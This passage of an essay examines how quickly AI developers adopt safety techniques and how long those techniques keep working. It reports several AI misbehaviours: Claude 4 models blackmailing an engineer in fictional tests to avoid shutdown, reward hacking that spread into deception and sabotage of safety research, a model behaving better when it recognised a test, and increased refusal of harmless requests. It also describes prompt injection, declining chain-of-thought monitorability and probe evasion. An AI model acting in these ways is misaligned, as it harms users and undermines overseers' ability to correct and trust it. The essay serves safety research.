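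Reading a model's visible reasoning is the best current example. Many models write out their reasoning as they work through a problem, and a person or another AI system can check that text for signs of trouble. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommended using it alongside other methods and warned that developers' decisions could weaken it.

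Less than a year and a half later, in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported that visible reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make monitoring possible are declining. Models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to.

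AISI had expected some decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties were weakening faster than anticipated. Visible reasoning is still useful, but developers can no longer count on it staying that way.

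A short shelf life makes a long adoption lag much more damaging. If both start from the first positive result, then

years of protection = shelf life − adoption lag

with a minimum of zero. A technique with a three-year lag and a four-year shelf life gives one year of protection. Bringing it into use a year sooner would double that, and a year's further delay would leave nothing. If developers used it properly in only half of the relevant cases, the one year would be worth about six months of full protection.

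Nobody knows in advance how long a technique will work, and an average can mislead. If a technique is equally likely to work for two years or six, the average is four. But with a three-year lag before adoption, it is equally likely to give three years of protection or to stop working before anyone uses it.

The subtraction also assumes that a technique's shelf life runs down whether or not anyone uses it. That seems roughly right for visible reasoning, since models will keep getting better at solving problems without it. The assumption is wrong for techniques that fail because opponents adapt to them. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic mainly after doctors start prescribing it, and people look for ways around an AI model's filter once it blocks them. Adopting such a technique later also delays its failure, so less protection is lost, although people go unprotected in the meantime.

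Developers can prepare replacements for techniques that won't stay useful for long. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is monitoring a model's internal activity directly, which could reveal reasoning the model does not write down. For now, AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning.

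## How fast frontier AI developers adopt safety techniques

A safety technique that stops working after a few years is much more useful if developers adopt it within months. Frontier developers often adopt their own techniques that quickly. Dates for eight recent techniques suggest that the company behind each one was using it within seven months of publication, and sometimes earlier than publication. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took about five and a half years to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT.

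It is much harder to tell how quickly other companies follow, because companies rarely say how they train their models.

### Five ways to train a model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced people's judgements about harm, but not about helpfulness, with a model's own, guided by a short list of written principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train a reward model, as RLHF does with people's choices. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human feedback.

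The instruction hierarchy protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text that a model will read, such as an email telling an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the application developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in web pages or emails. When instructions conflicted, they usually trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Its defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get round a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused harmless requests more often.

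Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests.

Inoculation prompting asks a model for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it afterwards. This can help when some training examples reward cheating on programming tests and the developer cannot find them all. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asked for the cheating. When the instruction was removed after training, the model cheated less than one trained on the same examples in the ordinary way, and it had learned to program about as well. The likely reason is that the instruction already makes the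 model cheat, so training has less to change. The technique worked in all four settings they tried, but the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. In some cases it also made models more willing to follow harmful requests.

A later Anthropic study used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating made it worse. The bad behaviour may not disappear entirely, because a prompt resembling the training instruction can bring it back, according to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). A short second round of training, with fewer than 200 examples, removed most of that effect.

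*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the methods Anthropic developed after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the training examples also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

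A different set of examples, in which Claude gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, cut misbehaviour almost to zero with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of look-alike dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, although Kutasov and colleagues tested them mostly on Anthropic's smaller models.

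### Monitoring and inspecting a model

Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's screening models, originally increased the computation needed to run the main model by almost a quarter. Activation probes add much less because they reuse calculations the main model has already made.

As a language model reads a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of harmful intent in these numbers. The simplest version gives a prompt the score

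score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for word j, n is the number of words, and w is a set of weights learned from labelled examples. If the score passes a threshold, the developer can block the request or check it more closely.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. One reason is that the probes averaged scores across all the words in a prompt, so 50 words asking for help with a cyberattack make up only 0.5% of the average in a 10,000-word prompt. One of their solutions was to use the score of the highest-scoring word instead. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model given the same task, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy seemed to improve further when they used a language model for the 8% of prompts that the probe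 was least sure about. The probes still did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

Developers can also study a model's internal workings before they release it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, failed. Anthropic later used similar methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal signals linked to recognising artificial test scenarios. When researchers suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved more often, so part of its good behaviour in tests may have depended on recognising that the scenarios were artificial.

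### The dates

| Technique | First public result | First use by the company behind it | Lag | First documented use by another developer | Do most developers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 (Claude) | 3 months | Google, December 2023 or later | AI feedback in general, yes; this method, unknown |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | July 2024 (GPT-4o mini) | 3 months | Unknown | Unknown |
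| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 (o1) | About −2 weeks | xAI, April 2026 | Unknown |
| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | 4 months | Unknown | Filters in general, yes; this method, unknown |
| Activation probes | 2016 (basic idea); January 2026 (Google's version) | By January 2026 (Gemini) | Zero or negative for Google's version | Unknown | Unknown |
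| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | By November 2025 (Claude) | Under 2 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Interpretability before release | March 2025 | September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 6 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Methods of Kutasov and colleagues | May 2026 | November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | About −5 months | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" does not mean that nobody else uses a technique. Some of the dates also need explaining.

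Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude* (2023), does not mention Constitutional AI, but in a later post Anthropic dates its use of the method in training Claude to 2023. A small group of business partners had tested Claude for several months before the launch, so the first use outside the company may have come before March.

The date for the instruction hierarchy is firmer, because Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the first model to apply the method. The evidence that inoculation prompting is used in real training comes from a news report, The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Anthropic said in its November 2025 study that it was already using the method as a backstop against cheating it had failed to detect.

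How quickly other developers adopted Constitutional Classifiers depends on how the technique is defined. OpenAI was using a separate AI monitor to block dangerous biology questions in April 2025, a month before Anthropic put its classifiers into a product. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) shows that the company had model-based filters for biological and chemical weapons by August, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the biology filter missed a restricted request. This evidence doesn't show that either company copied Anthropic's method of training classifiers from a written constitution.

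### Inside a company

The dates support the expectation that companies adopt their own techniques within months. In medicine, a change in treatment typically reaches half of eligible patients 10 to 20 years after a convincing trial. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because first use in one company's product comes much earlier than routine use across a profession, though one product can reach hundreds of millions of people.

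Most of the delays found elsewhere are short or absent inside an AI company. The researchers who developed a technique can help apply it, and the company can decide for itself when the evidence is good enough. The company also replaces its models often. If it trains a new model every four months, a technique that becomes ready at a random time waits an average of two months for the next one.

Anthropic's response to the blackmail problem is a rare case where the whole process is visible. The company found the problem while assessing Claude 4, which it released in May 2025. In September it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test. That model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with better methods and released in November. Anthropic therefore took about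 four months to release a narrow fix and six to release a broader one.

Kutasov and colleagues published the methods more than five months after that, so the lag measured from publication is negative, although the work took half a year. OpenAI likewise published deliberative alignment about two weeks after releasing the full version of o1, which it had trained with that method, and Google already had probes running in Gemini when its paper appeared. In such cases the measured lag depends on when the company chose to publish, and is almost no evidence of how fast it can turn an idea into a safeguard. The publication date matters more for other companies, since they could not easily copy the method before then.

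A safety technique can enter use quickly and still work unreliably. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested whether models follow the developer's instruction when a user's instruction contradicts it on matters such as the format of an answer. GPT-4o mini, the first model with the instruction hierarchy, did so only 45.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for a large Llama model. OpenAI's models had a clearer advantage when the conflict was over safety. In *IHEval* (2025), GPT-4o scored about 94 out of 100 on such conflicts, while Llama 3.1 70B scored under 30 and Mistral Large about 21.

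OpenAI kept improving the technique after first using it, which a single date of first use doesn't show. In March 2026, almost two years after the original paper, *IH-Challenge* (2026) introduced a new set of training examples for it. OpenAI reports that training on these examples raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user from 83% to 95%. The alignment tax was small but noticeable, as the share of comparisons in which people or automated judges preferred the model's answers to o1's fell from 71% to 66%.

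### Between companies

Techniques seem to take longer to reach a competitor, although very few cases have usable dates. The table includes two safety techniques from outside the original eight and, for comparison, two developments that made AI more capable or more useful.

| Development | First published or released | Documented at a competitor | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, December 2022 | Google, December 2023 or later | 12 or more |
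| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI, December 2024 | xAI, April 2026 | 16 |
| Safe completions | OpenAI, August 2025 | xAI, April 2026 | 8 |
| Petri 2.0 | Anthropic, early 2026 | xAI, April 2026 | About 3 at most |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, November 2024 | 2 |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic, November 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 | 4 |

Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes a way of producing safety training examples that was "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI". Google used its own content policies as the constitution and had a model revise answers and choose between them. This passage may have been added after the report first came out in December 2023, because Google later revised the report and the current text mentions a product launched in February 2024.

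The clearest evidence comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI trained the model on examples that reason about its refusal policy, a method the company calls "similar in spirit" to deliberative alignment. In some areas, xAI also used training similar to OpenAI's safe completions, which teach a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of simply refusing.

These lags are upper limits, because xAI may have used the methods before describing them. By August 2025, it had already tried a simpler version of the same idea. It included its refusal policy in the instructions Grok 4 received with every conversation, and found that the model reasoned about the policy and refused far more harmful requests. Writing a policy into a prompt takes much less work than training a model to reason about it, which may be why xAI started with the prompt. Deliberative alignment also requires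 a reasoning model, and xAI released its first one only in February 2025.

Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to test how another behaves, spread faster. Anthropic publishes its code. Version 2.0 appeared in 2026, and by 7 April xAI had built its own auditing tool from it. A competitor can download and modify a program within days, but to use a training technique described in a paper, it has to recreate the data and work out many unpublished details. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such details may matter when other organisations try to reproduce their results. Researchers who want other companies to adopt a technique should publish working code and, where it is safe, the training data.

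Ideas from universities can take longer still. Alain and Bengio described linear probes in 2016, more than nine years before Google reported using probes to protect Gemini. That figure exaggerates the delay, because researchers first used probes to study what a network had learned, and in 2016 there were no widely used chatbots to protect. In 2025, Anthropic researchers were studying probes as a way to detect misuse with little compute, so Google's lag from that proposal was about a year at most. Most of that time was maturation lag, since the probes had to work on the long and varied prompts that users write.

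Grok 4.20's results show that copying a competitor's training method is not enough to match the competitor's safety, and that even a documented transfer may bring little protection. The model refused almost every harmful request in ordinary conversation, but as an agent using tools to carry out tasks, it complied with 30% of malicious requests, compared with 14% for Grok 4. Prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4. The comparison does not show that the new training failed, because Grok 4's instructions included explicit warnings and refusal training is not mainly a defence against prompt injection.

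### Capability methods and AI products

Reasoning models, which are much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models, spread quickly. OpenAI released an early version of its first, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about its training, to try to keep the method secret. Four competitors still matched the basic method within six months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable preview ten weeks after OpenAI's. Google followed in December, and xAI and Anthropic in February 2025.

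OpenAI built deliberative alignment on the same kind of model and published a full paper about it, but the earliest documented use at xAI came 16 months later. The most plausible reason for the difference is commercial, because customers notice better reasoning but seldom notice how a model learned to refuse.

Openness can also speed up the spread of useful products. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024. OpenAI announced support for it four months later. The protocol was useful to OpenAI's customers straight away because other companies had already built connections that used it.

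Some capability methods also spread slowly. In January 2017, Google researchers described the modern form of "mixture of experts", which saves computation by using only part of a network for each word. Google did not announce a Gemini model built this way until February 2024. The idea needed years of engineering, much as RLHF needed better language models, so even methods in commercial demand can take a long time to mature.

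The gap in adoption speed between safety and capability methods is also probably smaller than it looks. A reasoning model's release is public, but outsiders usually learn about safety training only if the company describes it. xAI, for example, could have adopted something like deliberative alignment a year before it said so.

In some of these cases, AI products reached the public faster than either kind of method spread between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by about 30 countries, came out when ChatGPT was a little over three years old. It finds that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, and estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. With that many users, a safeguard added three months after a product's release can come too late for a large share of the harm it was meant to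 prevent.

### How secrecy distorts the dates

Selective publication makes companies look faster at adopting their own techniques than they are. A company has more reason to publicise a method it uses than one it abandoned, so the adoption dates have the same survivorship bias as those in medicine. Kutasov and colleagues are unusually open about what did not work, including their first attempts to train on look-alike dilemmas, but their report is still about a project that succeeded.

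For transfers between companies, secrecy mostly has the opposite effect, because an unannounced use leaves the cell "unknown" or gives it a date that is too late. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a major model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The card it published in August described several safeguards. xAI may already have been using some of them in July, but someone compiling these dates then would have found no record of any.

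Companies also describe borrowed ideas loosely. "Inspired by" could mean anything from a complete reimplementation to a shared general aim, and two companies can reach the same idea separately. Google's Gemini report, for example, describes training models to reason about safety policies, which resembles OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The date of this passage is also uncertain, so Google's work may be older than OpenAI's paper.

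Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a filter for biological weapons could help people get round it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company adapted its safeguards to the capabilities of each of the three models, and a full account of the differences could show attackers which model to try. But dates alone would rarely help an attacker. Companies could list the main safety methods used for each model and the month each method entered training, which would let researchers measure these lags properly.

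It is clear that companies can put their own safety techniques into products within months, and that they publish some of them only afterwards. Techniques probably take longer to reach competitors, but there are too few reliable dates to tell whether the usual delay is closer to six months or two years. In most of the documented transfers, the adopter was xAI, which may not be typical.

### What reviews of safety frameworks show

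Safety frameworks are easier to date because companies publish them. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta released one that February, and xAI released a draft. The practice took 17 months to spread from Anthropic to the other four companies, and Meta and xAI probably acted because of the deadline.

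A company needs more than a framework to adopt safety techniques effectively. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies had expanded or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Without a numerical threshold, a company can wait until it sees the results to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

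The institute credited Anthropic with a fairly detailed framework that commits it to outside audits, but urged it to reverse a change made in the third version. Adoption can therefore go backwards, because a company that writes its own rules can loosen them. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its overall judgements may be harsher than other reviewers' would be, but any reader can check whether a framework contains a numerical threshold.

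Companies also differ in when they apply the same safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Deployments* (2025) surveyed developers on whether outsiders had finished testing a model before it was widely used inside the company. One said the testing had finished by then, another said it finished only afterwards, and a third said only the tests for certain dangers came first. Staff may give a new model access to valuable code and computers, so testing that finishes after internal use begins comes too late to prevent some of the most serious accidents.

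## Lead time: when research must start to be used in time

A safeguard protects people only if developers are already using it when the danger arrives, so the research behind it has to begin much earlier. A project's lead time is its research time plus its adoption lag. If a technique takes two years to research and three years to adopt, researchers must start at least five years before anyone needs it.

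Nobody knows when the need will arise, so a planner can only estimate the chance of being ready:

chance of being in time = q × P(R + L ≤ T)

Here R is the research time, L is the adoption lag, and T is the time from today until the technique is needed, all in years. The probability that developers ever adopt the technique is q, which can be low. Of the 101 promising medical discoveries described earlier, only five had reached licensed use two decades later.

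Multiplying the chance of being in time by the value of the technique gives a score for comparing projects.

### A worked example

The three projects in the table are invented. Suppose that developers are certain to adopt all of them eventually, so q is 1, and that T is equally likely to be 2, 4, 8 or 16 years.

| Project | R | L | Lead time | In time if T is | Chance | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
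| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 or 16 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |

C would do the most good if it arrived in time, but it probably won't, so B scores higher. Cutting B's adoption lag from three years to one would shorten its lead time to three years. B would then also arrive in time if T were 4, and its score would rise to 2.25.

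Faster research can have the same effect. If AI made research ten times faster, B's lead time would fall to 3.2 years and its score would again be 2.25. C's lead time would fall only from 13 years to 10.3, leaving its score at 1.25. Ten of those 13 years are adoption lag, which faster research does not shorten.

The scores change in jumps because T has only four possible values. B's score doesn't improve until its research is twice as fast, which cuts its lead time to exactly four years. If the possible dates were spread more smoothly, each month saved would improve the score slightly.

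The ranking also depends heavily on T. If all four dates were half as far away, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, A would still score 1.0, but B would fall to 0.75 and C to zero.

### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasters disagree about T by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give some of the shortest estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they expect AI to overtake human AI researchers within about a year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks this is possible but slightly less likely than not. Much longer estimates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events), in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

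| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather have AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
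| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |

The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century. If we allow for the 20% chance that it doesn't, their answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

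Different definitions explain part of the gap. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and is on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could take over the research at one company well before it meets that definition.

The panel also answered before some important evidence came out. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

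The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August, and the big revision followed in November. The expected date can therefore move by more than a year during a two-year research project.

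*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes two good objections to the new forecast. First, METR's study of how fast AI is automating AI research does not show that an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that excels at everything else, since progress in other fields may require data that takes a long time to collect. Second, Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, in which case AI accounts for less of the speedup.

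Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly.

For example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

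This record is a reason to take dates in the next few years seriously, although someone who was right about 18 months of progress may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Planning depends heavily on which forecast is used. If work on the invented projects starts in December 2026, even C, ready at the end of 2039, would have about an 80% chance of being in time under the experts' dates. Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, even A, ready in December 2027, would have only about a 35–65% chance if people need the safeguards once AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything.

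### What the formula leaves out

The formula has a single date of need, but safeguards are needed at different times, so a planner should estimate T separately for each technique. Mowshowitz distinguishes, among others, the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until AIs are visibly in charge. A company needs a way to supervise automated researchers before it first uses them internally, which may be months before it releases the same model to the public. A filter for questions about biological weapons is needed as soon as any available model can give dangerous answers.

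R, L and T are also unlikely to be independent. If AI makes safety research faster, it will probably make capability research faster too, so a short R will tend to come with a short T. The speed-up may also be much smaller than the tenfold one in the example. Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster, but Tadepalli doubts such figures. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

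When OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep its latest models, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This figure probably understates the total effect of AI, because the researchers were comparing the latest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. But if research on project B went only 1.3 times faster, B's lead time would fall from 5 years to about 4.5, and its score would stay at 1.5.

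The adoption lag may depend on T as well. Suppose B's lag is equally likely to be one year or five, which leaves its average at three:

| How B's lag relates to T | B's score |
|---|---|
| One year if T is 2 or 4, five years if T is 8 or 16 | 2.25 |
| Unrelated | 1.88 |
| Five years if T is 2 or 4, one year if T is 8 or 16 | 1.5 |

The first pattern is plausible because companies making rapid progress often replace their models, and each new model is a chance to add a safeguard. The last pattern is also plausible, because companies in a close race may put off anything that delays a release. The average lag is the same in all three rows, so a planner who knows only the average cannot tell which score is right.

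The formula assigns no value to work that arrives late. That is correct if the harm is a single irreversible catastrophe, but many dangers grow over time, and a late safeguard can still prevent the remaining harm. If B kept half its value when it was up to two years late, its score would rise from 1.5 to 1.88. C's score would not change, because if C missed the eight-year date, it would be five years late.

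A technique can also arrive too early. If A stopped working three years after its first positive result, it would protect people if T were 2 but not if T were 4, 8 or 16, and its score would fall from 1.0 to 0.25. For a technique that will only work for a short time, planners need to estimate the probability that it will be both in use and still working at T.

L may be the least reliable input, because past lags are a poor guide to future ones. The lag has been months inside AI companies and is typically a decade or two in medicine, but neither figure clearly applies to a technique that several competitors must adopt together, or to one that needs new hardware in every data centre. AI may also shorten the lag by doing the engineering needed to make a technique usable, but it can't do much about delays caused by negotiations or lawsuits. Trying several values of L is safer than relying on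 one historical average.

### Two models of safety research and computing power

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two models in autumn 2026 in which danger builds up gradually instead of arriving on a single date. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI progress.

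Both models cover a "takeoff period" that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. In the main scenario, a company moving at full speed completes this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. These numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. The length of the period is especially uncertain. According to Gan, the project's published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months but also give a 10% chance of it lasting longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

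Safety research lowers risk in the same way in both models. The hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe threatens each month, is

hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, k is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard. Knowledge grows each month by

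σ × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

where s is the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety research. At the usual share of 5%, the bracket equals 1 and S grows by σ, which Gan sets at 0.086. A month of research then removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. More computing power has diminishing returns, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest grows with the square root of s. Using 10% instead of 5% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and using everything speeds it up only 2.7 times.

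Nobody has measured σ. Gan chose its value so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is one way to interpret another judgement by the AI Futures Project.

In the first model, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% by reducing service to customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety research in the early months cuts it to 51% with the same reduction in service. Early knowledge helps more because it lowers the hazard for the rest of the period. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, concentrating the research early lowers it to 14%.

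Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power depends partly on how much of it customers could use after the period ends. If their share could then exceed about 64% of all computing power, slowing capability research would be the worse option, because it would delay that large increase in service. Otherwise, capability research should give up some computing power too. The threshold changes a great deal with other assumptions, such as how much customers value extra service.

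In the second model, the regulator caps the hazard at 0.049 a month and allows no AI milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in use would by itself create a hazard 57 times the cap. A company using all its computing power for safety research would need 17.2 months to reduce the hazard by that factor, and it has at most 30 months, the 18 originally scheduled plus the 12 of allowed delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

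Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the original schedule uses only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8% at that productivity, but customers get no service for 30 months.

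Neither model's equations include an adoption lag, so knowledge reduces the hazard as soon as researchers produce it, as though the company built every finding into all its models the same day. (The "R&D-model lag" in the second paper is a rule that makes companies use older models for capability research, not an adoption lag.) The lead-time formula does include the lag, but its weakness is that it represents the danger as a single date.

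If findings in the second model take L months to come into use, only knowledge produced by month 30 − L can protect people before the period ends. The first row of the table gives Gan's results, and the other rows repeat the calculation with a delay, assuming that no earlier findings are waiting to be used at the start.

| Delay before knowledge is in use | Productivity below which no policy can work | Productivity needed for Gan's policy |
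|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 12 months | 0.96 | 1.14 |

A value of 1 means that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. At that productivity, Gan's policy would still succeed with a six-month delay, which is similar to the longer lags seen inside AI companies. It would fail with a one-year delay, which is closer to the lags recorded between companies.

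In the first model, a delay matters most for research done late in the period. At full speed, about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. With a six-month delay, knowledge gained in month 9 would come into use in month 15, as those three months begin. Knowledge gained after month 12 would come into use only after the period had ended.

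## Which alignment research to favour, and when

The lead-time formula can show whether a project is likely to arrive in time. Choosing between projects also requires judging which problems will matter when the danger arrives and who else will be working on them. Researchers have disagreed about both since at least 2014.

### Waiting for a clearer view

Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people should usually leave work on a specific danger until they can see it more clearly. Someone who spent a decade on AI safety might find that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

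Some kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Correcting a mistaken direction helps for longer if it happens sooner, and an hour spent recruiting might yield a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentioned "serial depth", meaning that some research has to happen in stages, each depending on the one before. Adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start on such research. Ord was least sure of this point, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

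Events since 2014 partly support Ord. Nobody designing safeguards then could have known that chatbots would need protection from commands hidden in emails. But when Ord was writing, surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which left decades to wait.

Whether waiting is wise depends on the adoption lag. If researchers can see a danger clearly three years before it arrives, they can wait until then to start on a safeguard that needs one year of research and six months to adopt. If the safeguard needs two years of research and two years to adopt, they have to start a year earlier, when the danger is still unclear. Ord's advice therefore suits techniques with lags of months. With a lag of ten years, as is common in medicine, researchers have to start long before they can see the danger clearly.

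### Spreading effort across possible dates

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive favours some early work. If it comes soon, only people working today can help, whereas many people will have had time to work on its dangers if it comes late.

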